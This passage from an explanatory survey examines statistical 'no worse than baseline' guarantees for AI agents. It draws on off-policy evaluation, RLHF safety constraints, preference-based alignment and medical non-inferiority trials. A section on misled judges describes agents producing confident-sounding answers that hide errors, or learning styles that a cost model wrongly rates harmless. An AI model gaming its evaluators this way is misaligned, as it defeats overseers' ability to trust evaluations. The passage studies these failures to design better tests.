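| 200 | 2,550 | 1 million |
| 500 | 330 million | 130 billion |

Standard lower bounds on a candidate's return are loose mainly because a few runs can have enormous weights. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) collected 100,000 runs of a 20-step version of the car task, with an average weighted return of 0.191. The largest weighted return they saw was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. A standard bound depends on that maximum, and it put the candidate's return at no less than −5.8 million, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers'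 own method replaces every weighted return above a cutoff, here about 100, with the cutoff itself, and it gave a bound of 0.154. The replacement can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also valid for the true one.

Another remedy is to predict the candidate's return with a learned model of the environment. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) found that this needs far less data than reweighting alone, but errors in the model can bias the estimate. One of its two methods uses the model only to reduce the variance of the reweighted estimate, which avoids adding that bias.

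The data may also be informative under some rewards but not others, so *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2019) reverses the usual problem by looking for the rewards under which a given dataset could support a high-confidence improvement.

### Calibrating the departure

Since large probability ratios cause the variance, a designer can cap them. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy and a new policy trained for higher reward, and combine them as

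capped policy(a) ∝ min( new(a), c · safe(a) )

A small enough cap c yields the safe policy, and a large enough one yields the new policy. Suppose the safe policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the new policy gives them with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Only the third answer breaks a rule, so the new policy breaks the rule 60% of the time. This falls to 20% with c = 10 and to 4.8% with c = 2. A user who tolerates violations in 5% of answers would want a cap of about 2.1.

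The designer doesn't know these rates, so the method estimates them by reweighting labelled examples of the safe policy's behaviour. It also adds an allowance for the next, unseen action, which it treats as a violation with the largest possible weight. At c = 2, this allowance uses 4.5 of the 5 percentage points with 100 examples, but about half a point with 1,000.

Choosing the largest cap that looks safe would favour lucky estimates. The method instead starts with the smallest cap, raises it step by step, and stops at the first one that fails the check. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most

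α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where α is the tolerated loss, B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one example is replaced by another. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The theorem requires that the safe policy really does meet the limit α and that the situations the agent faces keep the same distribution. It also assumes exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so the practical version approximates them.

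In tests on three datasets where the agent chose which examples to learn from, the method kept violations at the target of 20%. In a simulated biological sequence design task, more than 80% of an uncontrolled agent's proposals became infeasible. Moderate limits, with α above 0.6, gave slightly better final designs because the agent wasted fewer trials. These tests used artificial constraints, so a violation did no real harm.

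The guarantee is an average over possible datasets as well as over situations. An average of 5% could mean that the method chooses a perfect policy for 19 datasets out of 20 and one that always breaks the rule for the twentieth. The test of Thomas and colleagues directly limits the share of datasets that lead to a bad policy. A limit on violations also doesn't ensure that the agent matches the safe policy's return. A designer could define the loss as lost return and set α to the safe policy's own average, but this leaves no room for the allowance, and the method would often choose the safe policy unchanged.

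### Testing a language model for harm

A language model can easily write new answers to held-out prompts, so testing it requires a way to score those answers but no reweighting. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use human comparisons to learn one score for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. They train the model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average harmfulness score below a threshold. They then test the trained model on held-out prompts. If a statistical upper bound on its average harmfulness score is above the threshold, the procedure returns no model, and the developer can go back to the original one.

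Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure returns a model above the threshold with probability at most δ. They assume that the average test score follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for a large sample, and that future prompts resemble the test prompts. They warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

With δ = 0.1, the procedure returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. This is consistent with the theorem but only weak evidence for it, because 30 trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. GPT-4 also compared the new model's answers to 100 prompts with those of a model trained by an earlier method, Safe RLHF. It rated the new model more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. On harmfulness, it rated the new model less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29.

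The threshold is a problem because comparisons don't determine the level of a learned cost, just as they don't for a learned reward. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the cost of harmful answers above zero and that of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so nothing in their comparisons makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. Testing the difference between the new model's cost and the original model's on the same prompts would fix this, as it does for rewards. It would also give a "no worse" guarantee, though only as measured by the learned cost.

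This approach suits single answers better than long tasks. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that errors in learned rewards and costs accumulate when an agent acts over many steps.

### Winning at least half the time

Instead of using a score, the designer can have people compare the agent's outputs with the baseline's. The agent is no worse in this sense if people prefer its output at least half the time, counting a tie as half a win. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines preference between policies this way.

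They look for a policy that meets the standard against every opponent:

max over policies, min over opponents, of Pr[ policy's answer preferred to opponent's ]

This is a game in which both players choose from the same policies and their win rates add up to 1. Neither player has an advantage, so the value of the game is one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the baseline.

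That policy may have to choose its answers at random. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three equally common types of rater each have one strong preference and are otherwise indifferent. Together, they prefer answer 2 to answer 1, answer 1 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 2, each time by two to one. Any single answer loses to one of the others, but an equal mixture of all three ties with every alternative. If one type is slightly less common than the others, maximizing a learned reward selects a single answer, which loses nearly two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the other answers.

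The same cycle shows a weakness in testing each new version only against the last one. A developer could replace answer 1 with answer 2, then answer 3, then answer 1 again, and every replacement would win two-thirds of its comparisons. A series of real improvements in return could never lead back to answer 1, because returns are numbers and each would be higher than the last.

In practice, the game usually includes a KL penalty on each player for departing from the reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game then has a unique equilibrium. The game's value is still one half in the form that Wu and colleagues use. If the opponent is the reference policy, it pays no penalty, so the equilibrium policy must satisfy

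win rate against the reference ≥ ½ + β · KL(policy‖reference)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The further the policy moves from the reference, the more often it has to win. A policy trained on finite data meets this condition only up to an error, and Wu and colleagues' bound on that error assumes that the true preferences are among the candidates.

### A majority win that lowers average welfare

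A vote counts the same whether the voter cares a little or a lot. Suppose 19% of users depend on safety warnings that the baseline includes and the agent omits. They value the baseline's answers at 1 and the agent's at 0. The other 81% slightly prefer the agent's shorter answers, valuing them at 0.1 and the baseline's at 0. If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with differences in value multiplied by 5, the agent wins 50.5% of comparisons. But average welfare falls from 0.19 with the baseline to 0.08 with the agent.

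Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a limit on this kind of loss. Let each user value answers between 0 and 1, and let b be the number that multiplies differences in value. A larger b means that users pick their preferred answer more consistently. For any two policies,

win rate − ½ ≤ b · [ ¼ · welfare(agent) − ℓ · welfare(baseline) ], where ℓ = (σ(b) − ½)/b

If the win rate is at least one half, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the agent's average welfare is at least 4ℓ times the baseline's.

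| b | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Guaranteed share of the baseline's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

The guarantee is weaker when users are more consistent. When users are inconsistent, how often they choose an answer shows how strongly they prefer it. A very consistent user chooses the preferred answer almost every time, whether the difference is large or small.

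Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the method's average welfare. For Nash learning, the worst-case distortion is 1/(4ℓ), or about b/2 when b is large. No method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per user, even with unlimited users. To show this, they construct a population that is evenly split on every pair of answers, although one answer is worth far more on average than the rest, so the comparisons can't be used to identify that answer.

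### Pooling raters into one reward

Ordinary preference training fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons, and its distortion can grow exponentially with b. A case adapted from the proof by Gölz and colleagues shows how this can leave the agent far below its baseline.

Let b be 10. One user in 5,000 values answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. Everyone else values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. The average value of A is therefore about 500 times that of B. Suppose almost all the recorded comparisons involve C. B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000 and A beats C about 2.2 times, because the few users who value B almost always choose it over C. The learned reward therefore ranks B above A.

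The baseline gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C, so a KL limit keeps the agent from switching to C. The agent switches to B instead, and average welfare falls from 0.05 to 0.0002. A direct test would detect this drop, because the agent would win only 38% of its comparisons with the baseline.

Pooling also hides harm to particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the optimal distortion bound within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The policy can give different answers to members of different groups. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The designer must name the groups in advance, and the number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the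 size of the smallest group.

### How many comparisons and trials

No finite test can show that a win rate is exactly one half or more if the truth is exactly one half. The designer has to tolerate a small margin d and test whether the win rate is above ½ − d. For a 5% chance of passing an agent that is right at the margin, and an 80% chance of passing one whose true win rate is one half, the number of comparisons is

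n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 0.25 / d²

The first two numbers come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Margin | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 620 |
| 2 points | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 15,500 |

These figures assume independent judgments. If each rater makes 20 comparisons and the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.1, the designer needs 2.9 times as many judgments, or about 11,200 for a margin of two points.

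This is practical for ordinary quality but not for rare disasters. If a disaster has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05 when p is one in a million, so about three million trials must pass without a disaster. If one disaster occurs during testing, the total rises to about 4.7 million. Even if one output in 10,000 were disastrous, the 3,900 outputs in the win-rate test would have a 68% chance of containing no disasters.

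Reweighting old data can't replace these trials if the baseline never took the dangerous action. Running the trials in the real world risks disasters, so the designer needs a simulator that reproduces the rare conditions in which they occur.

### Judges who can be misled

A consistent bias in the judge makes this test unreliable, just as it does a learned reward, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Suppose careful judges would prefer the agent's answers only 45% of the time. The actual judge chooses as they would in 90% of comparisons, but in the other 10% overlooks an error and chooses the agent's answer because it sounds confident. The measured win rate is then 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1, or 50.5%.

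A stricter pass mark can allow for this. If the agent's answers mislead the judge in at most a fraction f of comparisons, a true win rate of (1 + f)/2 with that judge is enough to show that careful judges would prefer the agent at least half the time. With f = 0.1, the pass mark is 55%. Estimating f requires people with more time or expertise to recheck a sample of the comparisons.

The fraction is likely to grow if the agent trains against the same judge that later tests it. Chittepu and colleagues use fresh prompts for their safety test but score the answers with the cost model they used in training. If the language model has learned a style of answer that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless, the cost model will probably make the same mistake on the new prompts. The probability δ covers unlucky samples of prompts, not errors in the cost model.

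A separate judge can catch some of these failures. For example, another language model usually chose the original teacher over the silent one that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained. Munos and colleagues also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare their trained models, so their results measure PaLM 2's preferences, which may differ from people's. A separate judge is less useful if it learned from the same raters as the reward model, because both may miss the errors those raters missed.

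## What the criterion leaves out

Using an agent may be a mistake even if it is no worse than its demonstrator and the data, the reward and the judges are all sound. Two policies with the same average return can spread their errors very differently over time and between people, and the demonstrator may be the wrong standard for the job.

### One mistake in a thousand places

An agent can meet the criterion and keep all of its demonstrator's faults. People tolerate some human error partly because people err separately. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of misjudging a new drug. If they err independently, about 10 get it wrong each year, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in ten million. If all 1,000 instead use copies of one policy with the same 1% chance, no hospital errs in most years, but all of them err together about once a century.

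Both cases have an expected 10 failures per year, so comparing average returns doesn't distinguish them. But failing hospitals can no longer send their patients elsewhere if 1,000 fail instead of 10.

Shared errors also make checking less useful. Two radiologists who each miss 10% of cancers would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, though the real figure is higher because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. If a policy misses 10% of cancers, a second copy of it misses the same ones, so the pair still misses 10%.

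Speed matters because people need time to notice a problem. A loan officer who decides 100 applications a day and gets 1% wrong makes 5 mistakes in a working week. An agent with the same error rate that decides 100,000 applications a day makes 5,000 mistakes before a weekly audit. It also makes 495,000 correct decisions, so speed doesn't make the average outcome worse, but 5,000 mistakes may be much harder to undo than 5.

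Copying does have one advantage, since a single correction can fix every copy. Respondents quoted in the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, listed such fleet-wide learning among the behaviours unique to automated vehicles. Correction helps with errors that recur and do limited damage each time, but it comes too late if the first error causes a disaster everywhere at once.

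A designer could account for scale by comparing the whole fleet of agents with a population of separate demonstrators, using a return that penalizes simultaneous failures. The theorems about a single agent and a single baseline don't do this.

### Who recovers and who does not

Averages can also hide harm to individuals. Suppose a baseline treatment cures 50 of 100 patients and a new policy cures 60. The table shows one way the new policy could still harm some patients.

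| | Recovers under new policy | Does not recover under new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers under baseline | 45 | 5 |
| Does not recover under baseline | 15 | 35 |

The new policy is better by 10 cures, but 5 people fail to recover who would have done so under the baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a definition that counts them. They compare each person's utility, U, with what it would have been under a default action or policy:

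harm = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(actual)) ]

benefit = E[ max(0, U(actual) − U(default)) ]

For each person, benefit minus harm is the change in utility, so the average gain over the default equals average benefit minus average harm. Here that is 15 − 5 = 10. A policy that helped 10 patients and harmed nobody would have the same gain, so an agent that maximizes average utility ranks the two policies equally.

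Richens and colleagues argue that doctors are not indifferent between two treatments with the same recovery rate if only one of them harms patients. In their example, an untreated disease kills half of its patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the first kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without treatment.

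Whether this difference should matter is partly a moral question. If nobody can tell in advance which 5 patients the new policy will harm, each patient has a 60% chance of recovery under it instead of 50%, and so has good reason to choose the new policy. If doctors can identify the 5, they can give them the old treatment and cure 65 patients, but the "no worse" criterion doesn't require this improvement. The stricter definition of Nadjahi and colleagues, which demands no loss from any starting state, protects the 5 only if the recorded state distinguishes them from the other patients.

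Richens and colleagues let a designer subtract λ times the harm from the utility. The default does no harm compared with itself, so if it is available, the best policy under this objective must satisfy

average gain over the default ≥ λ · (average harm)

This is a stronger "no worse" guarantee. The new policy in the table meets it for any λ up to 2. Such caution can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole built from clinical trials, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% but the treatment effect by only 2%.

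### Harm that data cannot reveal

A perfect trial of the two treatments would show the totals, 50 and 60, but not the four numbers in the table, because no patient can both receive a treatment and not receive it. With these totals, the number of patients harmed could be anything from 0 to 40. It is 0 if the new policy cures everyone the baseline cures, and 40 if the baseline would have cured all 40 patients the new policy fails to cure. Narrowing this range takes knowledge of how the treatments work, or an assumption, rather than more patients.

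Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the assumption explicit. Their policy-relative harm rate in state x is

HR(x) = Pr[ outcome under the new policy's action < outcome under the baseline's action, given x ]

They first assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the result. They must also assume a correlation ρ between the outcomes one patient would have under the two actions. If outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate is the bell-curve probability of falling below

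(baseline's mean − new policy's mean) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes. Suppose the new action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is 36% if ρ is 0, 13% if ρ is 0.9, and zero if ρ is 1. All three fit the same data equally well, so Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values.

They tested a simpler version on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, measuring harm against one fixed group of drug combinations. An agent that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With a moderate penalty and ρ set to 0, the outcome was 5.11 and the harm rate 8%. The treatment in the records did worse than both, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%. However, they list the same harm rate for the agent that ignored harm at every ρ, even though the formula depends on ρ, so the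 results don't seem to show how much the measured harm depends on the assumption.

The measure also has the weakness of an own-state comparison. It compares the agent's action with what the baseline's action would have achieved in the agent's current state, and it counts only the immediate outcome. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that enters Hell on its first step therefore has a harm rate of zero throughout.

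Penalizing harmful-looking actions through ordinary feedback does not fully replace this kind of reasoning. Richens and colleagues consider objectives that depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome, which include rewards learned from human feedback. They prove that for any such objective, some change in how outcomes respond to actions will lead the agent, even after full retraining, to choose a harmful action when another would do less harm without reducing utility. The theorem needs only mild conditions, but it does not show that such a change is likely.

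### When the baseline does not apply

Developers may want an agent for tasks that no person can do. A human demonstrator who can't do the task gets about as much reward as someone who does nothing, so "no worse" means only that the agent's benefits outweigh its harms on average. The methods for securing the guarantee don't help much either, because a mentor has no good answer to give, an imitator has no successful runs to copy, and a ban on unprecedented events could block the task.

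In other cases the demonstrator can do the task but performs differently from before. Medical statisticians use the term "constancy assumption" for the assumption that performance hasn't changed. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* (2021) illustrates it with an established vaccine that is 95% effective over two months but 88% effective over six. Suppose a trial shows that a new vaccine allows at most four times as many infections as the established one. The new vaccine is then at least 80% effective if the established one lets through 5% of infections, but the guarantee falls to 52% if the established one lets through 12%.

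Using the agent can change the behaviour and skills of the people around it. One respondent to the UK consultation warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles that seemed too cautious. Doctors who rely on an agent may lose practice, and a later comparison would then favour the agent because the doctors had got worse.

Replacing the baseline with each approved successor creates a similar problem. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on migraine trials, describes "bio-creep", the gradual loss of effectiveness when each new drug only has to roughly match the one before it. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment Effects on an Average* (2014) notes that regulators typically aim to preserve at least half of the older drug's effect. If three successive drugs each preserved exactly half, the third would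 have an eighth of the original drug's effect. The migraine article recommends basing the permitted loss on the original placebo-controlled trials. A developer could likewise test each new version of an agent against the original demonstrator.

### Relative standards in medicine

Despite these gaps, a relative standard is much more practical than an absolute one. It is hard to say what rate of missed cancers is acceptable, but researchers can measure whether a new method misses more than the current one.

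Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared screening with and without AI in a trial of nearly 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists either read each scan twice, as usual, or used an AI system that helped detect cancers and selected which scans needed two readers. The main measure was the rate of cancers found between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its standard because the upper end was below the permitted limit of 1.20, but this result doesn't rule out an increase of up to 18%. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms.

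This is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by less than a margin chosen in advance. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains that researchers usually choose this design for ethical reasons, since they shouldn't give patients a placebo when a treatment is known to prevent serious harm. It also warns that a drug can pass while being measurably worse. This happens, for example, when the margin is 2 and the confidence interval for the shortfall runs from 0.5 to 1.5.

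The comparison alone doesn't show that either drug works, because two useless drugs would also perform alike. Drug regulators rely on earlier trials in which the existing drug beat a placebo, and they use the relative test mostly to show indirectly that the new drug is better than nothing. Likewise, a guarantee that an agent is no worse than its baseline is little evidence of safety until someone has measured how safe the baseline is. Even when the existing drug is known to work, passing the test does not automatically mean that the new drug's benefits justify its risks, according to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

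### Careful and competent drivers

The law can respond to inherited faults by choosing a better demonstrator. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government's draft sets the minimum at that level. The government argues this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or impaired. Any human data used for comparison should come from sober, attentive, unimpaired drivers who follow the rules.

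Some respondents thought the standard too low for machines that never tire and may react faster than people. The government replied that nobody has defined a higher standard and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could already save lives.

A better baseline is also harder to measure. Crash statistics cover all drivers, and there is no record of which ones are careful. Waymo, an American driverless taxi operator, found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The UK Government takes this as evidence that current driverless vehicles are safer than the average driver, but the figure does not show how they compare with a careful one. The Government rejected a numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to test one, and proposes to assess behaviours such as anticipating hazards instead.

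The Act's second aim is for roads to be safer than they would have been without automated vehicles. This covers effects that a comparison of drivers misses. If every car were automated, crashed 20% less often per mile and travelled 50% further, total crashes would rise by 20%. Changes in how people drive near automated vehicles would also count, although nobody can observe what the roads would have been like without them. Under the draft, manufacturers should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so they could not offset many more deaths among cyclists with fewer among passengers.

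The principles were still a draft when MPs debated the subject in late November 2026, and they need the approval of both Houses of Parliament, according to *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026).

### Absolute limits

The main alternative is to fix a limit on harm that does not depend on a demonstrator. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer defines a cost as well as a reward and looks for the policy that solves

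maximize J(policy), subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The harmfulness threshold of Chittepu and colleagues is a limit of this kind. Li, Wu and Shi also describe a version in which the cost is the harm rate, so harm is measured relative to a baseline but the allowed amount is fixed.

A fixed limit doesn't loosen when the demonstrator is careless or gets worse. It can also account for scale. If society will accept one disaster a year from 10,000 copies, each copy may cause at most one in 10,000 years on average. But the limit covers only the expected number of disasters, so the failures could still all happen at once.

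An absolute standard requires the designer to name the harm and choose a limit, and there may be no good policy that meets it. A copy of the baseline always meets a relative standard. Suppose surgeons lose 2% of their emergency patients and the limit is 1%. An agent could meet the limit by refusing the riskiest operations, even if those patients were more likely to die without surgery. Comparing the agent with the surgeons on deaths among all patients, including those refused surgery, would reveal any additional deaths.

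Limits on outcomes also treat losses that would have happened anyway as if the agent had caused them. Richens and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manages a risky investment. It can add a guaranteed $10 to the return, change the size of the investment, or cancel it. An assistant penalized for variance in the return never chooses the $10, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant penalized for harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers the expected return.

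Relative and absolute standards can be combined. The UK test requires a vehicle to drive legally as well as safely, which adds traffic law to the comparison with human drivers. A designer could require an agent to be no worse than a careful demonstrator and set fixed limits on a few severe harms. If the demonstrator breaks those limits, copying the demonstrator is no longer a safe fallback, and the designer has to find a better one or not use the agent for that task.
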